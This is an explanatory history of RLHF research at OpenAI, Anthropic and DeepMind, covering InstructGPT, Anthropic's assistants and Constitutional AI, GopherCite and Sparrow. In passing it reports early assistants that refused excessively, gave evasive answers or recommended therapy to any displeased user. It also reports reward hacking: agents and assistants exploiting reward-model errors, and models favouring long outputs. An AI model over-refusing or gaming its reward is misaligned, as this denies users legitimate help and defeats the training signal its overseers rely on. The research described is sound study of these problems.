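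Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), and the training data took thousands of hours of labelling. Because of the cost, Stiennon and colleagues didn't test whether spending the same money on excellent example summaries would have worked as well. The paper therefore shows that human feedback beats imitation of ordinary Reddit users, but not that it beats imitation of careful, well-paid writers.

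### InstructGPT and the move into products

Christiano later wrote that the 2020 paper had refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of his team began applying it to the models OpenAI sold, and this work grew into a separate team under Ryan Lowe, who had also worked on the 2020 paper. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical research, and Jan Leike took over his team. Leike had joined OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind working on human feedback and reward modelling, according to Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

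By 2022 OpenAI was taking ideas from other labs as well as supplying them. Leike probably joined OpenAI too late to shape the start of InstructGPT, since OpenAI gave customers an early version in January 2021. But Ouyang and colleagues took their definition of the goal, a model that acts in accordance with its user's intentions, from the research programme that Leike and others had published at DeepMind in 2018. They took the words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" from Anthropic's first paper on assistants.

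InstructGPT came in three sizes, all based on GPT-3, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Its training covered far more than summaries, so the team needed a wide range of realistic requests. GPT-3's customers seldom wrote plain instructions, so contractors made up the first prompts. OpenAI trained an early model on demonstrations alone, offered it to customers on the Playground, a web page for trying out models, and used the prompts they typed there. The final datasets had about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, in addition to those for supervised fine-tuning. About 46% of the reward model's prompts asked for a piece of writing, and only 8% were chat. Outside researchers could copy the algorithm from the paper, but they didn't have a similar supply of requests from paying customers.

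About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the outputs, after a test of how well they recognised harmful text, among other things. Even for the largest InstructGPT, the team used a reward model of only 6 billion parameters, because training could become unstable with 175 billion. They again used PPO and a KL penalty, but found that the training made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this loss an "alignment tax" and reduced it by adding a third term to the objective:

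objective = r − β·log(π/π0) + γ·log π(x)

Here x is a piece of GPT-3's original training text, and γ sets the weight of the new term. The term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well while it learns to produce answers the labellers prefer. It removed most of the losses in performance, though some remained in translation and reading comprehension. Raising β worked less well.

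Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. They also preferred it about 73% of the time to a version whose training stopped after supervised fine-tuning, so the reward model and reinforcement learning added something to imitation. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

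Other groups were already teaching models to follow instructions without human feedback. Google's FLAN and another dataset, T0, added written instructions to standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. The comparison used requests from OpenAI's own customers, which favours a model trained on similar requests. The result also reflects a difference in what the datasets contain. Standard tests prepare a model poorly for open-ended writing and brainstorming, which made up about 57% of customers' requests, while classification and question answering made up only about 18%.

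This training also took little computing. The largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. A laboratory that already had a large language model could therefore copy the method with little extra computing, if it could also find and manage the labellers.

InstructGPT's remaining faults came partly from what its training rewarded. During training, labellers put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm, and the model usually did what people asked even when the result could be harmful. When told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. It also hedged too much on simple questions, possibly because labellers had instructions to reward expressing uncertainty. It accepted false premises too, giving several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The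 team planned next to train models to refuse some requests.

### What outsiders could see, and when

OpenAI released training code only with the first of the three papers. Its *lm-human-preferences* repository, created in September 2019, contains code for training a reward model and fine-tuning a language model against it, but not for collecting human judgements. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues released code for running their trained models, along with the human comparisons of summaries. Each comparison includes the post, both summaries, the labeller's choice and usually a confidence rating, which is enough for another group to train a reward model. The InstructGPT release was the least useful for repeating the work. According to the SourceForge page for *following-instructions-human-feedback*, it includes a model card, sample outputs and labelling guidelines, but not the full training pipeline.

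Customers could try OpenAI's instruction-following models long before they could read how the company had made them. On 27 January 2022, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that the models had been in beta for more than a year and were now the default. It called this the first use of OpenAI's alignment research in its product, and outlined the three training stages. Ouyang and colleagues submitted the full paper on 4 March.

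The models that customers used differed slightly from those in the paper. The early version of January 2021 had learned only from demonstrations. In a footnote to the 2022 announcement, OpenAI said that it had trained the new default models by a "similar but slightly different" method. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* points out that many people, its author included, had wrongly assumed that these models were trained with the paper's RLHF method. According to OpenAI's later index of its models, they had learned to imitate human demonstrations and model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7, so they learned from human judgements but without reinforcement learning. OpenAI used PPO and a reward model for a later version, text-davinci-003, which it released days before ChatGPT. A competitor who tested OpenAI's product in early 2022 could therefore see that people liked models that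 followed instructions, but had only the papers as evidence that reinforcement learning helped.

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | OpenAI's paper on style and summaries, with code, some human labels and small models |
| 2 September 2020 | OpenAI's second paper on summaries, with 64,832 comparisons and code for running the models |
| January 2021 | OpenAI's first instruction-following models, in beta |
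| December 2021 | Anthropic's first paper on assistants |
| 27 January 2022 | OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT |
| 4 March 2022 | OpenAI's InstructGPT paper |
| March 2022 | DeepMind's GopherCite, which answers questions with supporting quotations |

Anthropic's paper came out almost two months before OpenAI announced InstructGPT and three months before the full paper, so it can't have drawn on either publication. Ouyang and colleagues call it concurrent work. But Amanda Askell, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, is an author of both papers, and the dates don't rule out that Anthropic's paper drew on what former OpenAI staff already knew.

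GopherCite appeared in the same month as the InstructGPT paper. Its team could have read the January announcement, but that gave only a short outline of the method, and they would have had at most two months to use it. If they took anything from OpenAI's published work on language models, it much more likely came from the papers of 2019 and 2020.

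## Anthropic's assistants, 2021 to 2022

Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei were the only people who co-wrote all three of the papers that extended human-feedback training from Atari games to summaries between 2017 and 2020. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Anthropic published its first two papers on assistants in December 2021 and April 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. It did not reach the same result independently, because its founders knew OpenAI's research firsthand.

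### Who moved and who stayed

Twenty-two people wrote *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). All 22 also wrote *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), along with nine others. Very few of them had co-written OpenAI's papers on human feedback.

| OpenAI's papers | Authors | Authors who also signed both Anthropic papers |
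|---|---|---|
| 2017, with DeepMind | 6 | 2 (Amodei, Tom Brown) |
| 2019, style and summaries | 8 | 2 (Amodei, Brown) |
| 2020, summaries | 9 | 1 (Amodei) |
| 2022, InstructGPT | 20 | 1 (Amanda Askell, for work done while at OpenAI) |

Two of the 14 people who wrote the first three papers went to Anthropic. The core of the 2020 team did not join them, and none of its first four authors, Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Daniel Ziegler, co-wrote either Anthropic paper. Ouyang, Wu and Ryan Lowe stayed at OpenAI and worked on InstructGPT. Christiano and Irving left OpenAI, but not for Anthropic. Jan Leike also joined Anthropic, but not until 2024.

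Anthropic gained far more people from OpenAI's work on scaling models than from its work on human feedback. Eight of the 22 had co-written the GPT-3 paper, including Brown, its first author, and Jared Kaplan, who led Anthropic's 2021 project. Others had been close to the human-feedback work but had not co-written its papers. Jack Clark had read drafts of the 2017 paper, and Chris Olah had written a 2016 paper on problems in AI safety with Amodei, Christiano and others.

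Anthropic's papers also describe what each person did. For the 2022 assistant, Amodei led the effort to build and test the reinforcement learning infrastructure, and Brown led the engineering, including the design and stability of the reinforcement learning systems. Both had worked on training models from human judgements before, so they are the most likely to have brought know-how from OpenAI. But Yuntao Bai performed most of the RLHF experiments, and Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse built the training infrastructure and implemented PPO. None of those three had co-authored an OpenAI paper on human feedback.

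Bai and colleagues also admitted that they had little experience applying reinforcement learning to large language models. Some of their training runs became unstable, and they expected to do better once they had found more of the tricks that experienced practitioners know. A team that had brought all of OpenAI's practical skill with it would probably not have written this. Anthropic's model was about eight times the size of the largest model OpenAI had trained this way in 2020, which may explain some of the trouble.

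The two companies' researchers stayed in touch. Leike and Wu commented on a draft of the 2021 paper, and Christiano discussed the work with Anthropic's team. All three gave feedback on the 2022 paper, as did Jacob Hilton. These four also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, so some of OpenAI's team knew of Anthropic's work before it was public, and Anthropic's researchers had chances to hear about InstructGPT.

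### Goals, a prompt and a test of rankings

Askell and colleagues set out to build an assistant for any task that involves text. They called an AI system aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, words they chose because they were simple and memorable. A helpful assistant attempts the task, asks for missing details and redirects badly conceived requests, such as one for help building a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information and is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless assistant avoids offensive language and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. The team accepted that these goals can conflict. They wrote just over 200 conversations to test for the three qualities, each ending in a better and a worse reply.

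In its 2019 and 2020 papers, OpenAI had trained models to write in a cheerful style or produce good summaries. A general assistant was a much broader target, and it was at Anthropic that Amanda Askell developed the three goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

The team's first method required no training. They placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, before the user's text, and the model continued in the same polite and accurate manner. Two of the researchers had written this prompt without much planning. None of its conversations showed an assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. The prompt made small models perform worse on other tests but had little effect on large ones.

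A long prompt takes up space in the limited amount of text that a model can read at once. Askell and colleagues therefore trained the model to behave without the prompt as it would have behaved with it. They called this context distillation, and its loss is:

L = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X))

C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p is the model in training. KL divergence, which the KL penalty is based on, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. Simply fine-tuning the model on the 14 conversations would have a different effect. For example, a model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on that list becomes more likely to predict such lists but doesn't predict 64 straight away. Distillation trains the model to predict text as if it had just read the prompt. It worked slightly less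 well than the prompt itself, which workers preferred about 53% of the time.

OpenAI had shown that learning from comparisons beat imitation for summaries. Askell and colleagues then tested how general this advantage was by comparing the two methods on nine datasets. On the three where quality varied by degree, such as summaries, a reward model picked the better option much more accurately than a model trained to imitate good examples, and the gap tended to widen with model size. On the six where answers were simply right or wrong, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, there was little difference.

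Their intuitive explanation was that when quality comes in degrees, a team that relies on imitation must either keep only the few best examples or train the model to copy mediocre ones too. With comparisons, the team can also use the mediocre examples to show the model what is worse. The finding gave other laboratories a reason to expect that human comparisons would be worth their cost for open-ended conversation, where few replies are simply right or wrong.

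This part of the work relied directly on OpenAI. One of the three graded datasets consisted of summary comparisons that OpenAI had released in 2020. Askell and colleagues also used the usual loss for comparisons, which they credited to the 2017 paper.

The team added a stage of its own, preference-model pretraining, to reduce the number of human judgements needed. ("Preference model" is Anthropic's term for a reward model.) The stage came between ordinary language training and training on human comparisons. In it, the model learned from millions of pairs taken from public websites: more and less popular Stack Exchange answers and Reddit comments, and Wikipedia pages before and after an editor reversed suspected vandalism. When only 500 pairs were available for the final stage, the extra training clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller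 ones.

Pretraining worked better when the team discarded part of the ranking information. Where answer A had beaten answer B, they taught the model to prefer A labelled "good" to A labelled "bad", and B labelled "bad" to B labelled "good". With 500 pairs in the final training stage, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points on average over pretraining on the rankings themselves. Askell and colleagues suggested that a model trained on one website's ranking has to unlearn it before it can learn another, and a small experiment with artificial data supported this explanation.

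The 2021 paper contains no reinforcement learning. Anthropic studied reward models partly to predict how well reinforcement learning would work, reasoning that a model that can't recognise a good answer will struggle to learn to produce one. It was already using its chat interface to collect human feedback.

### Training on live conversations

The assistant of April 2022 had 52 billion parameters. Workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the freelancing site Upwork chatted with it about any task they liked. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that reply. In a separate task they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm. Anthropic's workers wrote their own messages and steered the conversation,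 whereas OpenAI's labellers had mostly judged answers to existing prompts.

Anthropic supervised its workers less closely than OpenAI had in the work it described in 2020. It selected workers mainly by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Its workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, while OpenAI's labellers and researchers had agreed on 77% when comparing summaries. Bai and colleagues called their own rate of agreement poor, but they had bet that a large and diverse set of judgements would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully checked one.

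Anthropic's researchers wrote that their reinforcement learning followed "the approach outlined in" the 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues: they trained a reward model on comparisons, then used PPO with a KL penalty. They said there was "no good reason" to use the reward model's raw score as the reward, and that they did so for simplicity because earlier work had. Since they adopted this convention without a reason of their own, it is good evidence that their method came from the earlier work.

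Bai and colleagues used a much weaker KL penalty, however. Its weight was 0.001, and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. When two replies differ by 0.1 points, the reward model predicts that a worker will prefer the higher-scoring one only 52.5% of the time. The team suspected that it could have done without the penalty.

They also noticed a regularity in how the reward grew. For much of the training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. If a gain of one point takes a divergence of 4, a gain of two points takes 16 (the numbers are illustrative). Their explanation applies to small changes. If δ is the size of the change in the model's probabilities, and a and b are constants, then:

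KL ≈ a·δ², and gain in reward ≈ b·δ, so gain in reward ≈ (b/√a)·√KL

KL divergence has a minimum of zero when the two models are identical, so it grows with the square of a small change. The starting model had not yet been trained for reward, so a small step in the right direction raises the reward in direct proportion. For small changes, reward therefore rises with the square root of KL divergence. This relation gives a rough forecast of how far a model must move to reach a given score. Bai and colleagues guessed that it might also mark the stage at which training brings out behaviour the model already had, before the model learns anything new. They noted a similar pattern in OpenAI's 2020 results, although Stiennon's team had not plotted them this way.

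High scores became less trustworthy as training went on. To measure this, the team split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the two models to train the assistant. The two gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores, a sign that the assistant was learning to exploit that model's errors. Larger reward models were harder to exploit than smaller ones.

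To address this, Anthropic collected new comparisons from the improved assistant, trained new reward models and assistants on all the data, and repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks. In a controlled test, the team trained one assistant on 44,000 comparisons from the earliest stage and another on the same number drawn equally from three stages. Workers clearly preferred the second assistant. The comparisons did become harder to judge, as a reward model was right on 74% of the earliest ones but only 67% of the latest.

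Bai and colleagues presented this retraining as a difference from InstructGPT, and in practice it was. Ouyang and colleagues said the same loop was possible, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The idea was older at OpenAI, though, where Christiano and colleagues had found in 2017 that feedback needs to continue during training. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect feedback in batches, with each new batch coming from the newly trained model, which is almost exactly Anthropic's cycle. Amodei and Brown were co-authors of both the 2017 and 2019 papers. Anthropic's contribution was to run the cycle for a general assistant and show that the fresh data helped.

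### Harmlessness and the comparison with rivals

Training for harmlessness raised a problem for Anthropic that OpenAI's papers had barely discussed. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting judgements of harm, and the reverse was also true. Early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

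Bai and colleagues attributed the model's excessive refusals to their data. Because workers had always chosen the more harmful reply, the conversations grew steadily more harmful and never showed a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. Refusing was easy to learn, and the data gave the reward model little basis for penalizing it. Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly fixed the problem.

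Workers preferred the finished assistant's replies to those of professional writers 56% of the time, although the researchers thought many of the writers' questions were too easy. On most standard language tests, the training improved the larger models but harmed those below about 10 billion parameters, a loss of the kind OpenAI had called an "alignment tax."

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described two recent systems, InstructGPT and Google's LaMDA, as particularly similar to their own. They considered InstructGPT's lack of harmlessness training the main difference. They said InstructGPT also had a stage of supervised learning, whereas Anthropic's assistant went straight from context distillation to reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's reward model had no more than 6 billion parameters, and its training included an extra term to protect its other abilities. LaMDA differed more, since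 Google had used supervised methods and had asked people to rate single replies instead of comparing two.

The InstructGPT paper came out only about a month before Anthropic's own paper, too late to be the source of Anthropic's method. Anthropic's weekly retraining alone took about five weeks, and it followed two rounds of data collection.

### Replacing human judgements of harm

In December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described how to train a harmless assistant without human judgements of harm. People supplied about ten written principles, the "constitution", and a small number of examples, and an AI model judged harm.

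The method starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful. When asked for something harmful, such as help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, it usually complies. The researchers then tell it to criticise its answer according to one of the principles and rewrite the answer. After several rounds, they fine-tune a language model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI model chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace the workers' judgements of harm in training the reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before.

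The researchers wanted a faster and cheaper method that let them change the assistant's aims without collecting new judgements. They also wanted to correct a fault in their earlier assistant. Workers had rewarded it for evasive answers to harmful requests, and after giving one it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers wanted the new assistant to explain its objections instead. In tests, workers preferred it to the assistants trained on human judgements of harm. However, the researchers had instructed them to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favoured the new method.

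This departed from OpenAI's practice, but only for harmlessness. The method started with a helpful assistant trained by ordinary RLHF, and people still judged helpfulness. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wrote that their method "partially replaces" RLHF, and they cited the 2017 paper as the source for RLHF. The idea that AI models could help people judge other models also came partly from OpenAI. The 2021 Anthropic paper cited two proposals of this kind from 2018, both of which Amodei had co-written while he worked there.

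### One research programme or two?

There is a good case for treating Anthropic's work as a continuation of OpenAI's research programme. Anthropic took over the comparison loss, the reinforcement learning procedure and the plan for repeated data collection, and a co-author of all three earlier papers helped run the project. Anthropic didn't need news of OpenAI's success to start. It also had the same motive as OpenAI. Askell and colleagues wrote that failures of control could have devastating results if future systems were more powerful and more widely used. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, refuses to count Anthropic as an independent case.

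The opposing case is that Anthropic made its own contributions and other groups used them. Most of the people who ran its experiments had not published on human feedback at OpenAI, and the company trained its own language models and collected its own conversations. OpenAI soon drew on Anthropic's work too. Ouyang and colleagues adopted the three goals for InstructGPT, and DeepMind's Sparrow used a version of them. By April 2022, the Google team behind the language model PaLM had measured how well people did on Anthropic's test of those goals. People averaged 75%, and Anthropic's reward model scored 86%. Anthropic also released its helpfulness comparisons, so other groups could train a reward model for conversation without data from OpenAI.

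These additions make Anthropic a research group in its own right from 2021, but not an independent discoverer of RLHF. It depended heavily on OpenAI for its method and for the knowledge that the method worked. It also drew from OpenAI a few senior people with experience of human feedback and many more with experience of large models, but it made little use of OpenAI's data. Anthropic is therefore not evidence that RLHF would have arrived without OpenAI's early research.

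The training methods that Anthropic credits to OpenAI in its two papers were all public by September 2020. If OpenAI had given up human feedback then, Amodei's group could probably still have trained its assistant by the spring of 2022, perhaps with a little less advice from former colleagues. InstructGPT was not necessary for a second laboratory to train an assistant, although Anthropic's was still a research model in April 2022, when OpenAI already had a product on sale.

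## DeepMind's work from reward modelling to Sparrow, 2018 to 2022

Three DeepMind researchers co-wrote the 2017 paper on training agents with human comparisons, so DeepMind didn't need a recruit from OpenAI to learn the method. In March 2022 it published GopherCite, a question-answering model trained on comparisons, and in September it published the assistant Sparrow. By then Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's first published work on language and human feedback, was running a safety team at DeepMind. The origin of the methods behind these two systems is less clear, because they could have come from DeepMind's researchers on the 2017 paper, from OpenAI's later papers or from Irving.

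### Games with demonstrations, 2018

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tried to fix a weakness of the 2017 method. An agent that starts out acting at random shows people little worth judging, and in a hard game it may never progress. Four of the six authors worked at DeepMind and two, Irving and Amodei, at OpenAI, so Irving had worked with DeepMind's researchers before he joined DeepMind.

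The team first had the agent imitate recordings of an expert player, then trained it on comparisons of short clips, as in 2017. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, though in most runs a program with access to the game's score made them.

Agents trained this way beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and outplayed the expert in Pong and Enduro. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons without recordings made no progress. Human judges did clearly worse than the program in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in some direction, and this trapped the agent in repetitive, unproductive behaviour.

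Ibarz's team also froze trained reward models and trained new agents against them. In three games the predicted reward climbed while the real score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly rewarded. When comparisons continued throughout training, the team saw only temporary drops. In 2022 Anthropic addressed the same problem in a language model by retraining its assistant weekly.

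Ibarz and colleagues called the 2017 paper the "direct predecessor" of their work and said that its tasks, rewards and way of learning from preferences were similar to theirs. They also listed the older academic research, including the papers from Texas, Paris and Darmstadt. They took their imitation method from Todd Hester and colleagues at DeepMind, and replaced the 2017 paper's training algorithm for games with one that estimates the future reward of each possible action. They also stopped choosing clips by the predictors' disagreement, which had worked no better than choosing at random.

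In 2020, OpenAI also settled on imitation, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning for its work on summaries, and Amodei co-wrote both papers. That isn't strong evidence that OpenAI learned the order from this project because, as Ibarz and colleagues pointed out, the first published version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had already started from human demonstrations.

### A research programme for reward modelling

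The same month, DeepMind's safety researchers proposed taking the method much further. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) presented training on learned rewards as a general way to create agents that act on their users' intentions. None of its six authors worked at OpenAI.

The plan assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is often easier than producing it. The second assumption fails when a task is too large or technical for a person to judge. For such tasks, the plan includes recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on easier tasks help the user judge a harder one. A user training an agent to write a fantasy novel can't read every draft, but other agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The user would have trained each of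 these helpers with a reward model too.

Leike and colleagues used an analogy from Irving's 2018 paper on debate to explain why this might work. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take a computer an extremely long time, but a proposed trip is quick to check. By analogy, each added layer of helpers should let the user check a harder class of problem. Leike and colleagues left open whether the helpers' mistakes would add up from one layer to the next.

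"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) proposed letting users give instructions and feedback in ordinary language, partly because a reward model that works with language might generalise in ways that people can predict. It also suggested "red teams" to search for weaknesses in a reward model, and limits that would block unacceptable actions outright. All of these have counterparts in Sparrow. But the experiments it proposed to start at once were with agents in games and simulated environments, while OpenAI's team was already building software for language models that year.

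Leike and colleagues cited the 2017 paper for learning from comparisons, along with work by Julia Kreutzer and colleagues at Heidelberg University, who had trained translation software on human judgements. They described recursive reward modelling as an instance of iterated amplification, an idea that Christiano and Amodei had helped develop at OpenAI. Christiano, Irving and Amodei gave detailed comments on a draft, as did Vlad Firoiu, Jonathan Uesato and Iason Gabriel, who later co-wrote the Sparrow paper. The plan was DeepMind's own, but the two companies' safety researchers were still exchanging ideas freely at the end of 2018.

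### Human judgements in a simulated playroom

A separate DeepMind group, the Interactive Agents team, came to human feedback from robotics-like tasks. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), the team trained agents to move around a simulated room, handle objects and talk with people. The agents learned mainly by imitating people. Human judges rated them by watching videos or interacting with them directly. The team trained models to predict these ratings and used the models to test new agents without asking people again, but not to train agents.

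The next paper, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), explained why the team would eventually want to train on such judgements. People can ask an agent for almost anything in an open-ended room, and whether it has done it well is often a matter of opinion, so nobody can write the reward as a program. The team left learning from rewards for later, arguing that people would be more willing to keep interacting with an agent that already had some basic competence.

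DeepMind took that step in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), published the month ChatGPT was released. One player in the room set tasks and another carried them out, and an agent learned by imitating the second. Other people then watched videos of agents at work and marked them. DeepMind trained a reward model on these marks using the Bradley–Terry formula, then used reinforcement learning to improve the agent against that model. When people later worked with the agents in real time, the agents succeeded 92% as often as humans in the same role.

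Both later papers credit the team's own earlier work for their imitation stage. The team added the reward model and reinforcement learning so late that it could have learned about them from any of OpenAI's papers, or from DeepMind colleagues who had used them since 2017, so the project isn't an independent discovery of RLHF. It matters more as evidence of why a second group at DeepMind wanted the method. The team turned to human judgement because nobody could write down a reward for its tasks, a reason that doesn't depend on concern about dangerous AI.

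### Irving's move from OpenAI

According to *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (Greenberg, 2024), Irving worked at Google Brain on neural networks that prove theorems and led OpenAI's Reflection Team. He was the last author of OpenAI's 2019 paper on style and summaries, and of DeepMind's December 2021 paper on Gopher, the 280-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind later developed into GopherCite. His influence at DeepMind may therefore have extended beyond human feedback to the language models themselves.

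In July 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Filan interviewed Geoffrey Irving for *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. Irving said that he, Christiano and Amodei had devised safety methods in which people and machines would talk through problems. They had studied these methods only through thought experiments and small mathematical models, and needed real language to test them. Irving said he had since "carried that forward at DeepMind" by scaling up models and then tuning them for safety algorithms. His account agrees with Christiano's later explanation of why OpenAI moved to language.

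Irving also described how one OpenAI project had led to GopherCite. His team had chosen to work on summaries because it seemed that a judge would need only the article. He later learned that a good summary may have to explain jargon that the article doesn't, or convert a sum of money into another currency. GopherCite was an attempt at a more natural task, in which people could ask about anything and the model could look up information to answer them. It also served his plans for debate, because a debate eventually comes down to particular facts, and quotations from documents greatly increase the number of facts the judge can check.

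Irving did the same kind of work at both companies, and he said that a problem he met at OpenAI had shaped a project at DeepMind. That is much better evidence of transfer than a line in a career history. He told Greenberg that in OpenAI's first work of this kind, the model had learned to pick tokens, or word fragments, with more letters in them because judges preferred long answers. Sparrow's training included a small penalty for each additional token, which may reflect that experience. But OpenAI's 2020 paper had described the effect of length, so DeepMind's team could have learned about it without Irving.

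Irving agreed with Filan that methods for getting powerful behaviour out of weak human signals also make AI more capable, and so risk speeding up the arrival of very advanced systems. He accepted the risk because he thought people would need such methods to oversee those systems.

### GopherCite

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained Gopher to support each answer with a quotation from a web page. The software sent the user's question to Google and showed the results to the model, which wrote an answer followed by the quotation. A filter on the model's output ensured that the quotation matched the page exactly.

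DeepMind's team showed Gopher a few examples, had it generate tens of thousands of answers and asked contractors which were good, whereas OpenAI had paid people to write sample answers for InstructGPT. Supervised fine-tuning used about 5,000 of these generated answers and lasted only 60 steps. The team used only contractors who agreed with the researchers' preferences on at least 85% of a set of test comparisons.

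These contractors marked each answer as plausible or not, and as supported by its quotation or not. They also said which of two answers they preferred. A reward model with 7 billion parameters learned from 33,242 rated pairs. For reinforcement learning the team used the actor-critic algorithm from the 2017 Atari experiments instead of PPO. Training minimised a weighted sum of the KL penalty and that algorithm's own loss:

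loss = α·KL + (1 − α)·(actor-critic loss)

When α is close to 1, the training objective depends almost entirely on how near the model stays to its starting point. The team tried progressively smaller values, which raised the reward but made the answers less varied.

Judges then rated answers to short factual questions and to questions that called for an explanation. The table gives the share of answers they found both plausible and supported.

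| Version | Short factual questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one answer | 50% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 61% | 46% |
| Supervised, best of 64 by the reward model | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (factual) or 16 (explanations) | 75% | 67% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score for a single answer by about ten percentage points. Reranking raised the supervised model's score by 30 points on factual questions and more than 20 on explanations. Each test had only 115 to 121 questions, so the margins of error are six to eight points and the gap between 80% and 75% may be chance. Still, the best result on factual questions came without reinforcement learning and was close to the 84% for answers and evidence prepared by people. OpenAI's WebGPT, which also answered questions from web pages and came out while DeepMind's project was under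 way, showed a similar pattern.

How much the source of each stage matters depends partly on how much that stage improved the results. Most of GopherCite's improvement came from using a reward model to choose among answers, and DeepMind had been training reward models since 2017. Reranking does take more computation to run, since the system has to write up to 64 answers for every one it shows.

GopherCite could also answer "I don't know" when the reward model gave its answer a low score. When it answered only the 70% of questions on which it scored highest, over 90% of its factual answers and over 80% of its explanations were plausible and supported. But its answers rarely counted as true on a test built around common misconceptions, because a passage can support an answer and still be wrong, or come from a page about a fictional world.

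Menick's team wrote that its fine-tuning "follows" the 2017 paper and OpenAI's papers of 2019 and 2020. The team said its reward model and reinforcement learning mirrored the 2017 paper in particular, but added that others had been developing such methods "for over a decade", and cited the first Paris paper of 2011. It credited the KL penalty to OpenAI and to others, including Jaques and colleagues.

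Menick and colleagues were right about the field's age, but GopherCite was still not independent of OpenAI. The Paris group had trained small controllers for simulated robots. Of the three papers that Menick and colleagues say they followed, the two that applied the method to language came from OpenAI alone.

### How Sparrow works

Sparrow was DeepMind's first attempt at a general conversational assistant like ChatGPT, though its designers focused on helping people find information. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues started with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it a sample conversation to imitate, in which the assistant answers some questions and declines others.

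Sparrow's most distinctive feature is its set of 23 written rules. Some concern harm, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." Others forbid Sparrow to offer financial advice, claim to have a body or repeat itself needlessly. The team used published research to identify possible harms and consulted a DeepMind lawyer about legal, medical and financial advice. They kept each rule short enough for a person judging responses to understand without reading the others.

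People supplied two kinds of judgement. In one task, they read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several possible replies, usually four, two of which came with evidence from a web search. In the other, they received a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and reported whether they had succeeded. The team collected about 50,000 comparisons of replies, reused 23,412 from GopherCite, and collected 14,576 conversations from the rule-breaking task.

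DeepMind trained two kinds of reward model on this data. The preference model scores how much people will like a reply. The rule model takes a conversation and the text of a rule as input, and estimates the probability that Sparrow followed the rule. One network handles all the rules because the rule is part of the input.

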